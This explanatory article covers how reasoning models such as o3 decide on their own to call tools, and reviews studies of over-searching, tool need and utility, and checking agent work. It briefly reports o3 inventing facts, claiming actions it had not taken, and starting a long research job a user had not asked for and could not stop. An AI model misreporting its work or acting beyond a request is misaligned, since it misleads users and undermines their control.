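# How reasoning models use tools on their own: excessive browsing, improvised methods, and why their work is hard to check

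## Reasoning models that choose their own tools

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The leading ones can also use tools, such as a search engine, a program that runs computer code, a reader for uploaded files or an image editor. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and an outside program carries it out and returns the result. Users of earlier chatbots usually had to ask for a tool. Current reasoning models decide as they reason whether to use one, and they may call several in a row before the user sees anything.

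Developers call a model an agent when it runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes how probable every possible next token is. It chooses a tool only in the sense that the text it produces next is a tool call rather than more reasoning or the answer.

### One run of the loop

In the post that introduced its model o3, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who asks how summer energy usage in California will compare with last year's. The post lists only the main steps: a web search for public utility data, Python code for a forecast, a graph, and an explanation of what drives the prediction. The other details below are invented.

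The software around the model places the question in the model's context, the text it can take into account, along with a description of each tool and the format for calling it. The model first writes that figures from its training data will be out of date because the question is about a coming summer, and that a forecast will need last year's monthly consumption. It then writes a tool call, which consists of the search tool's name and a query such as "California monthly electricity demand", and stops producing text. A separate program reads the call, sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the context.

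The model now continues from a longer text. Perhaps the results give only yearly totals, so it writes a second query for monthly figures. Once it has them, it writes a short Python script. The software runs the script and returns either numbers or an error message. After an error, the model can rewrite the script and try again. It then makes another call to draw the graph. The run ends when the model writes an answer to the user instead of a tool call.

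The number of rounds is not fixed. The software may set a maximum, but otherwise the run ends when the model writes an answer. An early result also affects every later step. If the first search returned figures for electricity alone when the user meant all energy, including gas and gasoline, the script would still run without an error and the graph would look plausible.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

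OpenAI trained o3 to use tools by reinforcement learning. The developer sets the model a task, collects many attempts at it and gives each attempt a score. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine which token it is likely to produce next, so that the text of the high-scoring attempts becomes more probable and the text of the low-scoring ones less so. The procedure repeats over a great many tasks. Suppose that a model makes ten attempts at a question about last month's electricity demand. Three of them begin with a search and reach the right figure; seven answer from memory and get it wrong. After the adjustment, a search is somewhat more likely at the start of questions like this one. No programmer has written a rule about when to search. (Nor does the adjustment single out the step that helped: where the score covers only the final answer, a useless search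 inside a successful attempt becomes more likely too.)

OpenAI said it wanted the models to learn when to use tools as well as how. It reported that it had used about ten times more computing power on this stage of training than before, and that performance kept rising. In the two models' system card, a report on their tests and known faults, OpenAI (2025) added that such training leads its reasoning models to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. A model does roughly this when it reads a poor search result and rewrites the query. The launch post does not explain how OpenAI scored attempts that involved tools, so outsiders have to infer from the models' behavior what the training favored.

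### The release of o3

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on April 16, 2025. Earlier models could use a single tool when a user specifically prompted them to, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches o3 and o4-mini*. In *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a blog note on the system card, the developer Simon Willison described tool use inside the chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes the answer, as the new feature. A model that searches while it reasons can react to what it finds, instead of summarizing the results of a single query.

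By OpenAI's account, these were its first reasoning models that could use and combine every tool in ChatGPT, including web search, Python, uploaded files and image generation. They could manipulate images while reasoning too, for example by rotating or enlarging a photograph to read it. Fortune (2025) reported that in the launch demonstration o3 received a photo of a 2015 physics research poster, searched the web for more recent work and compared the results. Fortune also noted that nobody had yet independently verified the benchmark scores. With a Python interpreter, o3 scored 98.4 percent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, but a computer makes that exam considerably easier, and OpenAI warned against comparing this score with those of models without tools.

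Early users were delighted with o3, mostly because of its tools. Dan Shipper tested it before its release and described the results in Every's *Vibe Check* (2025). He gave it a photo of his piano and asked for the song title handwritten on his notebook. o3 cropped and resized the picture until the writing was legible, then read it correctly. Before interviewing the writer Kevin Kelly, Shipper asked what Kelly had said about AI tools. He was used to ChatGPT summarizing the top link or two, but o3 ran several searches across Kelly's website, X and various news sources. Such answers took between ten seconds and about five minutes, while OpenAI's dedicated research product needed ten to twenty minutes.

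Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who publishes as thezvi, collected many more reactions in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*. He used AI more than before because he no longer had to estimate each time whether a request would fail and waste his time. Mena Fleischman played down the advance more than anyone else in the collection, and perhaps described it most exactly. To Fleischman, o3 felt like its predecessor o1 with three to ten relevant search results pasted in ahead of every question. A patient user could have done that by hand with o1, but hardly anyone would have done it for every prompt. On this view, o3 improved on o1 more by saving labor than by being more intelligent, which fits Shipper's examples fairly well.

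o3 drew complaints as well as praise. On PersonQA, OpenAI's own test of factual questions about people, o3 gave more correct answers than o1 (59 percent against 47) but also made things up about twice as often (33 percent against 16). The system card attributed this to o3 making more claims overall and called for more research into the cause. Willison doubted that one internal test deserved the dozens of headlines it got, but users were reporting similar problems. Peter Wildeford counted three fabrications in about ten hours of use, including a false statement about what he had done in an email o3 drafted for him. Others caught o3 claiming to have taken actions it hadn't. A week after the release, Axios' *Advanced AI gets more unpredictable* cited a study of financial analysis in which o3 came first among the models tested but was accurate only 48.3 percent of the time and cost the most per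 query.

The first reactions to o3 were mixed. In a short post in April 2025, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about the practical use of AI, praised the amount of complex work that o3 could do from a single prompt. "It just does things," he wrote, adding that this "makes checking its work even harder, especially for non-experts." Much of the later discussion starts from this remark, which thezvi reproduced in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*.

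Mollick made the remark in a parenthesis in a short post and offered no evidence, but the reasoning is easy to follow. A user who leads a chatbot through a job in six prompts sees six intermediate results and can object to each. If the user hands over the whole job in one prompt, they see the final result, and ChatGPT hid some of the intermediate work by design. Wildeford, citing the standing instructions that OpenAI gave o4-mini, noted that the model could run Python privately, without showing the user. A reply to Mollick's post predicted that prompting would turn into "prompt auditing". Mollick returned to the role of expertise within days. In a passage that Willison (2025) excerpted on April 20, he argued that models like o3 were superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others, and that it often takes human expertise to find out which are which. He developed the worry about checking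 in a later essay, where he compared such models to wizards.

### From o3 to late 2026

o3 is by now a museum piece. OpenAI has withdrawn it from ChatGPT, and the launch post carries a banner to that effect. The habit of choosing tools has gone the other way and become standard, in one case to the point where a programmer cannot override it. Programmers who build on a model have often had the option of forcing it to call a tool. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, rejects such a request with an error message, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and its reasoning cannot be switched off either.

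Models now take on much longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. For o3 it was about an hour and a half. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which retells a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains on some tasks and weaker results on work that calls for judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning is probably part of the reason, since it needs a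 score, and a computer can score a proof or a program far more easily than the choice of a research direction.

Figures from real work are lower than benchmark scores might lead one to expect, though they are rising quickly. OpenAI published data on its own researchers' use of agents on November 18, 2026. As Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports them, the estimated share of tasks that agents finished on their own changed between March and October as follows:

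| Length of task for a human | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. The average also covers a wide range, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, treats data like this from OpenAI and Google as proof that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He notes that at a stricter standard of 80 percent success, progress inside OpenAI between June and October was much slower than the well-known forecasts implied. He may be right about the forecasts. But when an agent finishes 46 percent of such jobs, someone still has to check which ones it didn't finish.

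Increasingly, that somebody is not a specialist. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) dates the shift to the beginning of 2026, when ordinary people started letting agents operate their desktops and manage their calendars and files. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 70.2 percent of sampled individual users of Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work, had given it at least one task that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6 percent had given it one that would take more than eight hours. These figures count requests, whether or not they succeeded, and a language model estimated the durations; OpenAI calls the thresholds directional. According to the same report, the number of individual users who are not software developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. Inside OpenAI, more than a quarter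 of what staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. Many of these people are delegating work they could not have done themselves, which was the case Mollick had in mind.

### Three separate questions

A reasoning model can use tools too much. It may run fifteen searches for a fact that it would have stated correctly without any. Every search takes time and money, so these searches are wasteful even if the model's methods are ordinary and its answer is right.

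A reasoning model can use methods that nobody expected. Shipper once asked o3 to find a remark in a podcast he had watched, without saying how, and o3 found a way to get the video's transcript. He was pleased, and the method wasn't wasteful. But a model that chooses its own method may also choose one that the user would have ruled out if they had thought to.

It can be unclear whether a result is right even when a model uses only the tools it needs, in the expected way. When o3 read the song title in the photograph, Shipper could check it at a glance because the notebook was his. To check the California forecast, a user would have to trace the figures to their source, read the script, and notice if the model had substituted electricity for energy without saying so.

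## When a tool call is worth making

The number of tool calls alone is not enough to tell whether a model overuses tools. Fifteen searches are too many for a question the model can answer correctly without searching, but may be too few for a survey of an unfamiliar field. Judging a call requires knowing how well the model does the task with and without the tool.

In May 2026, researchers used ideas from decision theory to build a framework on this comparison. *Need* is how far the model falls short of a full score on a task without the tool. *Utility* is how much the tool changes the model's score. *Affordability* matters when there are fewer calls available than tasks that would benefit from one.

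### Why utility cannot exceed need

Suppose that every task gets a score from 0 to 1. Let *a* be the model's score alone and *t* its score with the tool. Then:

- need = 1 − *a*
- utility = *t* − *a*

Since *t* is at most 1, utility (*t* − *a*) never exceeds need (1 − *a*). The gap between them is 1 − *t*, the part of the need that the tool leaves unmet. Since *t* is at least 0, utility can fall as low as −*a*. When a model already does well alone, a tool can therefore improve its result only slightly but can make it much worse.

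If a model answers one kind of question correctly 60 percent of the time alone and 85 percent of the time with search, its need is 0.40 and the utility of searching is 0.25. If it answers another kind correctly 97 percent of the time alone and 94 percent with search, its need is 0.03, which is the most that even a perfect search engine could add, and the utility is −0.03.

Looking something up can make an answer worse, as one of the group's examples shows. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download, for a paragraph about "Sky Blue". Without search, the model described the color, and every claim was correct. With search, it got results mostly about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. It wrote about the club instead, and only 58 percent of its claims were correct. The need for search was 0, and its utility was −0.42.

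### Sharing out a limited number of calls

Suppose the model faces 100 questions and may search for only 30 of them. The two kinds above make up 80, and the other 20 concern obscure local matters that the web barely covers. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of question | Number | Right alone | Right with search | Need | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 60% | 85% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
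| Well known | 40 | 97% | 94% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Obscure | 20 | 20% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Without any searches, the model gets 66.8 questions right on average. It gets 74.3 if all 30 searches go to ordinary questions, but only 71.3 if they go to the questions with the greatest need, because 20 of them then go to obscure questions. A limited number of searches should go to questions where searching will improve the answer, even if other questions have more room for improvement.

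With no limit, the best plan is to search for the 60 ordinary and obscure questions, which gives 78.8 right answers. Searching for all 100 costs two thirds more and gives 77.6. A price per search changes the sums in an obvious way. If a right answer is worth a dollar, a search with a utility of 0.10 is worth ten cents, and anyone paying more than that is losing money. (The same subtraction applies to the second search, the third and so on, and a model that continues after it reaches zero is over-searching.)

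A model can't use the table to decide whether to search, because the score with search doesn't exist until after the call.

### How far seven models departed from the standard

The group tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six tasks. Three used web search: paragraphs about 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations, 500 real user queries, and 314 short factual questions. The other three used a calculator: word problems with large numbers, chains of multiplications, and squares of very long numbers.

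The researchers tested each model with no tool, with a tool it had to use every time, and with a tool it could choose to use. They used the first two conditions to measure true need and utility. For *perceived need*, they asked the model whether it knew the answer or needed help, without describing the tool. For *perceived utility*, they used the third condition and counted each call as a judgment that the tool would help.

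The table below gives some of the scores. Brackets show the percentage of tasks on which the model used the tool. The last column is the score from picking the better of the two results for each task after the fact.

| Model and task | No tool | Tool every time | Model's own choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, paragraphs | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-5.5, short questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
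| GPT-5.5, multiplication chains | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (66%) | 1.00 (1%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, paragraphs | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, multiplication chains | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 (61%) | 1.00 (10%) |

GPT-5.5 used the calculator on two thirds of the multiplication chains, although it got only about one in a hundred wrong without it. This wastes a little money but does no harm. On the short questions, it searched almost half the time and gained one hundredth of a point. Searching on only the right 11 percent of those questions would have gained eleven times as much. On the paragraphs, GPT-OSS-120B searched only half as often as it should have.

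Overall call rates don't show how many individual decisions were wrong. In a further run with a different search engine, the group sorted GPT-OSS-120B's decisions on the 500 paragraphs. They counted a search as helpful if it lifted the score into a higher band (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.9, or 0.9 to 1). The model searched 144 times, and 79 of those searches helped, so nearly half did not. It also failed to search in 94 cases where a search would have helped, which means it missed more than half of the useful searches.

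A model's stated need for a tool doesn't reliably predict whether it will call the tool, either. GPT-OSS-120B mostly called the tool when it had stated a need. GPT-5.5 sometimes called it after reporting no need, and its reports both overstated and understated its actual need. Rewording the question about need also changed the answers noticeably.

Needing a tool isn't enough to justify a call. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, got all 1,000 of the long squares wrong without the calculator, and still got them all wrong when it used the calculator on every one. It needed help with every problem, but the calls had no utility because it could not operate the calculator or make use of the result. On the word problems, forcing it to use the calculator corrected 10 wrong answers and made 219 correct ones wrong.

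To test affordability, the researchers gave the models a budget of $10,000 for 500 questions and told them what each search cost. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still went over budget, even when they were shown how many calls they had left. When they had to work out that number themselves, they all lost control of their spending. The models were also poor at saving searches for the questions that would gain most. Because they met the questions one at a time, they couldn't know whether a later one would gain more from a search, so I would discount this last result somewhat, though not the overspending.

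Several features of the study make the gaps look larger or less certain than they might be in ordinary use. The best choice relies on hindsight, so no real policy could match it. GPT-5.5 ran with some randomness in its output, so part of its apparent gains and losses may be luck. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the claims in the longer answers, and the group describes its comparison with human checkers as limited. Those answers were scored by the share of claims that were correct, which favors vague writing. The open models could produce only 512 tokens per answer, far fewer than a model like o3 produces in an extended run. None of this affects the multiplication results, where the answers are exact and needless calls are easy to identify.

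### Estimating need from inside the model

A language model turns the text of a question, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers called hidden states, and computes the next token from the last of them. Earlier studies had found that hidden states carry information about whether a model can answer a question correctly, even when its output doesn't reflect this.

The group used this to build what they call a latent need estimator. They trained a small neural network to predict whether the model would fall short without the tool, using the final layer's hidden state at the end of the question as input and the results of the runs without tools as labels. They did not change the language model. To test the estimator on new questions, they split the data into five parts, trained on four and predicted the fifth, and repeated this for each part.

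One measure of such an estimator is how often it ranks a question the model needs help with above one it doesn't. Random guessing would succeed half the time. On the paragraphs, the estimator succeeded 78 percent of the time for GPT-OSS-120B and 80 percent for one of the Qwen models, but only 55 percent for Mistral's model. Similar estimators of utility did worse for most models. This makes sense because need depends on the model and the question, while utility also depends on what the search engine returns and how the model uses the results.

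The group then used the estimator to decide which questions got a search. With enough searches for 40 percent of the questions, GPT-OSS-120B's score on the short questions rose from 0.52 under its own choices to 0.57. The group calls the improvement under a budget consistent, but with searches for 20 percent of the paragraphs, the same model did slightly better by its own choices (0.68 against 0.66). On the real user queries, with no budget, the estimator lowered the model's score from 0.57 to 0.50. Searching every time had also lowered the score on those queries, from 0.53 to 0.45. An estimator of need sends a model to search where it is weak, which lowers the score if the search results make its answers worse.

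Hidden states are one of several signals that could govern the decision. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods based on a model's uncertainty. In the simplest, the model drafts an answer and calls a tool only if its uncertainty passes a set threshold. Other methods train the model on examples that mark the limits of its knowledge. Thresholds are easy to apply but brittle, and training takes more resources. Zhang and colleagues also point out that most methods address whether to call a tool but not what to do about errors in its output, which is again the utility problem.

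### Sorting tasks in advance

Running every task twice takes a lot of work. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks by kind instead. They counted a tool as necessary if it does something a language model inherently can't, such as changing a record, fetching live or private data, handling more data than fits in the context, or doing complex computations. Their benchmark, published in June 2026, has 310 tasks that need tools, 398 that don't (translation and summarizing, for example) and 368 mixtures. A question that asks for the capital of France and today's weather there is a mixture, because the model should know the capital but look up the weather.

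Li and colleagues tested 18 models on the tasks in two ways. First the model named the tools a task required, without using any. Then it did the task with tools available. The score in each case is the number of tools that appear in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. If a task needs only a weather service and the model also consults an encyclopedia, it scores one half. If a task needs no tool, a single call brings the score to zero.

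On the tasks that needed tools, every model scored above 96 percent at naming them. The tasks that needed none went much worse:

| Model | Named no tool | Called no tool | Named none, then called one | Passed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% | 45% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 55% | 24% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 41% | 22% | 59% |
| Qwen3-Max | 13% | 19% | 7% | 96% |

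GPT-5 almost always stated correctly that it needed no tool, but in 39 percent of cases it then used one anyway. Better self-assessment would not be enough to fix such a model, because it often fails to act on assessments that are already correct. The newer GPT-5.5 was less often correct about not needing a tool, and more often used one after saying it didn't need to.

But it also passed far more of the tasks, and other models showed the same pattern. Eleven of the 18 models called a tool on more than two thirds of the tasks that supposedly needed none, and ten of those eleven passed at least 83 percent. Of the seven models that called tools less often, six passed only about 60 percent. This would be strange if the calls were pure waste. The tools may have helped, in which case the tasks needed them more than their label suggests. Or perhaps the grader, GPT-4.1, favored runs with tool calls,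 since it looked at the whole run as well as the answer. The models also differ in many other ways. The more laborious method would help settle the question because it compares the same model with and without tools.

A deeper weakness of the labels is that whether a task needs a tool depends on the model as well as the task. A multiplication that Llama 3.2 gets wrong may be easy for GPT-5.5, so no single label can be right for both. Li and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that future models may no longer need tools for tasks now marked as needing them.

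### Three hard cases

Some facts change after a model has learned them. The short questions in the May study included who performed at the 2024 Super Bowl halftime show, which will never change, and who is the richest billionaire in China, which may change in a week. Suppose a model learned the second answer perfectly, and there is a 10 percent chance that the answer has changed since then. The model will be right 90 percent of the time, so its need is 0.10. If search gives the current answer 98 percent of the time, the utility of searching is 0.08.

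The arithmetic works as long as the score reflects the world as it is today. But nothing inside the model changes when the ranking does, so it can confidently give the old name, and an estimator that reads its hidden states can't detect the change either. Both could still identify the question as a kind whose answers go out of date. A sensible policy would run a search for such questions even when the model is confident, and more readily as its training data age.

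A model may also search only to give the user a source for checking the answer. In his review of o3, thezvi counted such sources as an advantage of the model's browsing. But if the model already knows the answer and the score counts only correctness, need is zero and the search is a waste. The May study gave no credit for sources, although it required the grading model to attach one to three web addresses to each of its verdicts.

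The framework can account for such a user only if the score changes. If the answer and a supporting source each earn half the marks, a model that answers correctly from memory scores 0.5. Its need is then 0.5, as is the utility of a search that finds a good source. So a call can be excessive for one user and necessary for another who typed the same question. Without more information about the user, the model can't reliably decide whether to search.

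The last case is addition. thezvi reported a test in which one user, Colin Fraser, asked o3 to add numbers of 40 to 100 digits. It got 87 percent of the 490 sums right, so the average need was 0.13. A line of Python adds such numbers exactly, so the utility of running it would also have been close to 0.13, about the maximum possible.

thezvi wondered why o3 hadn't simply used Python. It is possible that it couldn't. ChatGPT gave o3 Python by default, but programmers who reached the model through OpenAI's separate interface for software had to supply their own tools, and thezvi's account leaves open which route Fraser took. With Python available, o3 passed over a cheap call that would have removed nearly all its errors. Without it, the 87 percent is only a measurement of need and says nothing about o3's choice of tools.

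Either way, a standing rule to run code for every long sum would work better than trying to predict which sums need it. The errors looked mostly random to thezvi, and a user can't spot one wrong digit in a 70-digit total. Running the code also takes almost no time or compute.

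## Excessive searching and how it is measured

In April 2025 Divia Eden paid for a month of ChatGPT to see why people were excited about o3. She gave it a medical and psychological problem and asked it to go slowly, checking its guesses with her before building on them and summarizing regularly so that they shared the same understanding. When she mentioned that a plan might help, o3 started what she called a "multi minute research project". By the time she wrote her post, which thezvi reproduced, o3 had gone through 20 sources and estimated that it was less than halfway done. Eden couldn't find a stop button and asked her readers whether there was one.

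Eden thought o3 was much smarter than the other models she had tried, and she didn't say whether its research was any good. Her complaint was about control, because a passing remark had started a long job that she hadn't asked for and couldn't stop. Researchers have mostly measured something narrower, which is whether extra searches improve the answer. The 20 sources in Eden's case might have done so, even though she wanted none of them.

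### Where searching stops paying

The most detailed study so far is *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and Duke University. It uses a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. A response is correct if it gives the right answer to an answerable question or abstains from an unanswerable one, meaning that it withholds a direct answer. Over-searching begins when another search adds little or nothing to the share of correct responses while the cost keeps rising. In the terms of the last section, the average utility of the next search has fallen to about zero.

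The definition applies to the whole set because single runs are erratic. A model can reach the right answer for a bad reason, or find it after two searches and lose it after the third. The definition also doesn't specify how many searches are reasonable, which Xie and colleagues think depends on the purpose: a casual chat can stop early, a medical diagnosis justifies more effort, and legal research requires such complete coverage that the idea of over-searching hardly applies.

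One study tried to count needless searches question by question. It took the questions a model had answered correctly, removed the model's searches one at a time from the end, and had the model answer again using those that remained. The smallest number of searches that still gave a correct answer was the optimum. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70 percent, or roughly one needless search for every four questions. The count leaves out the questions the models got wrong, which probably include the longest futile searches.

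### Questions without an answer

The group's benchmark, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions. Half of them have no answer as asked, for one of three reasons:

- *Answer unknown.* "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"
- *False premise.* "How many eggs do tigers lay?"
- *Underspecified context.* "What is the capital of Georgia?" It could be Tbilisi or Atlanta.

A model can abstain by saying it doesn't know, by correcting a false premise (tigers don't lay eggs), or by asking for clarification (which Georgia the user means). The researchers took the unanswerable questions from existing test sets. They then searched other sets for answerable questions of similar content and length, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to, so that a model couldn't tell the two halves apart by style.

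GPT-4o-mini graded the responses. It and two other language models agreed with one another about nine times in ten. A human annotator who checked 100 responses to unanswerable questions agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 84. In ten of the 16 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini counted the response as an abstention and the human did not, so the abstention scores may be slightly too high.

### Tokens per correctness

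To compare gains with costs, Xie and colleagues introduced a measure called tokens per correctness, or TPC. The cost of one question is:

cost = generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × number of searches

TPC is the total cost of all the questions divided by the number of correct responses. Lower is better.

Suppose a model answering a question from memory generates 300 tokens and reads 400, for a weighted total of 300 + 100 = 400. With search, it generates 900 tokens, reads 6,000 and runs three searches, for a total of 900 + 1,500 + 1,500 = 3,900. If 100 questions all go this way and searching raises the number of correct responses from 55 to 58, TPC rises from 727 to 6,724. Because TPC is an average over all correct responses, it understates the tokens needed for each additional one. The three additional correct responses took 350,000 more weighted tokens, or about 117,000 each.

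One of the chosen weights in TPC looks wrong. Input tokens count for a quarter because GPT-4o-mini's price per input token was a quarter of its price per output token. The 500 is supposed to be the price of a search expressed in output tokens. But the group cites prices of $5 for a thousand searches and $0.60 for a million output tokens. By those prices, one search is worth about 8,300 output tokens, so TPC gives searches too little weight. Using the price-based weight would raise the score of the searching run in the example from 3,900 to 27,400.

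TPC counts reasoning as well as searching. Without a search tool, o4-mini had a TPC of 722 and GPT-4o-mini had one of 176, because o4-mini is a reasoning model. A high TPC is therefore evidence of over-searching only when the same model is compared with and without search.

### What search gained and what it cost

The researchers made this comparison for nine models. With search, each could make up to ten calls per question to a copy of Wikipedia. The averages were:

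| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstentions from unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| TPC | 382 | 765 |

The paper describes these changes as a gain of 24.0 percent and a loss of 12.8 percent, which are relative figures. In percentage points, search produced a gain of 13.3 and a loss of 7.0.

Much of the drop in abstention comes from a single model, Hermes 3, which has only 3 billion parameters. It abstained from 60.8 percent of the unanswerable questions without search and from 27.5 percent with it. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7 to 50.2 percent, and Kimi K2 abstained slightly more often when it could search. The models did worst on underspecified questions, but they already did badly without search, abstaining from 28 percent of them, compared with 22 percent with search. Presumably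 they assumed one meaning of an ambiguous name such as Georgia and answered.

On accuracy alone, search still comes out ahead. With these averages, it would lower the overall score only if about two thirds of the questions were unanswerable. The stronger case against it is the doubled cost, and this grows as the model is free to search more. For o4-mini, the group raised the maximum number of searches step by step:

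| Maximum searches | Correct overall | TPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.70% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.05% | 9,120 |

Answer accuracy leveled off at about seven searches. Abstention declined from 52.3 to 46.3 percent over the whole range, so the overall score had stopped rising by three. From none to one and from one to three, each thousand tokens of added TPC bought almost 0.9 points of overall accuracy. After that they bought nothing. (The shape of this curve is a safer guide than its height, since the main comparison puts o4-mini's TPC at only 1,020 with a maximum of ten searches.)

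Raising o4-mini's reasoning setting from low to high increased its TPC from 517 to 1,492, while answer accuracy rose only from 74.1 to 74.6 percent and abstention fell from 46.6 to 45.4 percent. Xie and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoning encourages over-searching. It may, but longer reasoning would raise TPC even if the number of searches stayed the same.

The system with the highest TPC was o4-mini-deep-research, which OpenAI built for long research jobs. Its TPC was 38,900, over 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search, and it had the best answer accuracy of the three OpenAI systems in that comparison. Short factual questions are a particularly unfavorable test for such a product, because questions like where the last World Cup was held don't require long research.

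For most of the models, failures to abstain used more resources than any other outcome. The models searched repeatedly for something that didn't exist and then answered anyway.

### Poor sources and long conversations

Six of the models answered the same questions with four different sources:

| Source | Right answers | Abstentions | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia from 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
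| Wikipedia from 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Web text with Wikipedia removed | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

With the noisy web text, the models got nearly as many questions right, but at 3.6 times the cost. With live search, they got the most questions right and abstained least often. Xie and colleagues think the mixed evidence on the web makes it harder for models to recognize that a question has no answer.

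People write about what they know far more often than about what nobody knows. Only 13 to 22 percent of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. The models abstained 16 to 20 percent of the time when every document seemed to support an answer, and 89 to 99 percent of the time when every document indicated that there was none.

This doesn't prove that the documents caused the abstentions. A search for a famous unsolved problem returns many pages that call it unsolved, and a model would probably recognize it without them. To test this, the group added ten artificial documents per question to the source, all indicating that the question had no answer. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points. The planted documents may have ranked too low in the results, or the ordinary ones may have outnumbered them.

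Earlier turns of a conversation also affect whether a model abstains. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of one to nine turns that all ended with the same question. The model became less likely to abstain from an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, while its abstention held steady or improved a little after a series of unanswerable ones. TPC rose with conversation length in every case. Some of that rise is probably built into the formula, because a longer conversation gives the model more input to read.

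### Telling the model when to stop

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions. Xie and colleagues tried three versions, again on six models. They told the model that abstaining was acceptable, gave it examples of good abstentions, or had it judge whether a question was answerable before answering it.

| Instructions | Right answers | Abstentions | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
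| Abstaining is acceptable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Examples of abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Judge the question first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |

On average, the new instructions raised abstention by 11.5 points, reduced answer accuracy by 1.6 points, and lowered the cost. This is a good trade on a test in which half the questions are unanswerable. The gains and losses balance when about one question in eight is unanswerable. If only one in twenty were, the instructions would lose more right answers than they gained abstentions. The benchmark takes its questions from other benchmarks, not from search logs, so it can't be used to determine whether ordinary users' questions are unanswerable often enough for the instructions to help. Some losses were also larger than average. Llama 3.3's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.3 to 65.8 percent when it was told that it could abstain.

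*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) examines agents that judge a search result to be useless and then query the same source again. Permission to stop made Qwen3-8B, a small open model, stop earlier, but without regard to the evidence. In one condition, where the source failed three times and then recovered, the model answered 55 percent of the questions before it had seen any real results. This suggests that agents don't keep searching simply because they think they aren't allowed to stop. Telling agents about their budget mostly led them to stop when it ran out. An instruction to search less may therefore reduce the number of searches without improving the choice of which ones to skip.

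### BrowseBench and misplaced trust

A needless search wastes money and can also do harm, because the model may rely on false information it finds. *The Web Tool Trap* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2026) introduces BrowseBench, a benchmark that measures this and two other faults. It has 1,500 information-seeking scenarios, 300 each from culture, technology, medicine, the environment and finance.

*Excessive conservatism* is the group's term for searching for something the model already knows. For instance, a phrase that suggests recent events can set off a search for a fact that never changes. *Over-trust* is the uncritical use of false information from the web, measured as a share of the false information retrieved. *Planning deficiency* covers both packing several questions into one query and sending overlapping queries. The group measured planning by the difference between the number of steps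 taken by the agent and by an expert.

| Model | Unnecessary searches | False information used | Difference from expert's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24.8% | 28.0% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 32.5% | 37.9% | 3.1 |
| o4-mini | 36.5% | 45.0% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.9% | 67.7% | 4.7 |

o4-mini did worse than GPT-4o on every measure, which fits the idea that reasoning models are more prone to over-searching. But the paper is only three pages long and doesn't explain how the researchers established what each model already knew. The planning score has a flaw of its own: an agent that takes three steps too few gets the same score as one that takes three too many.

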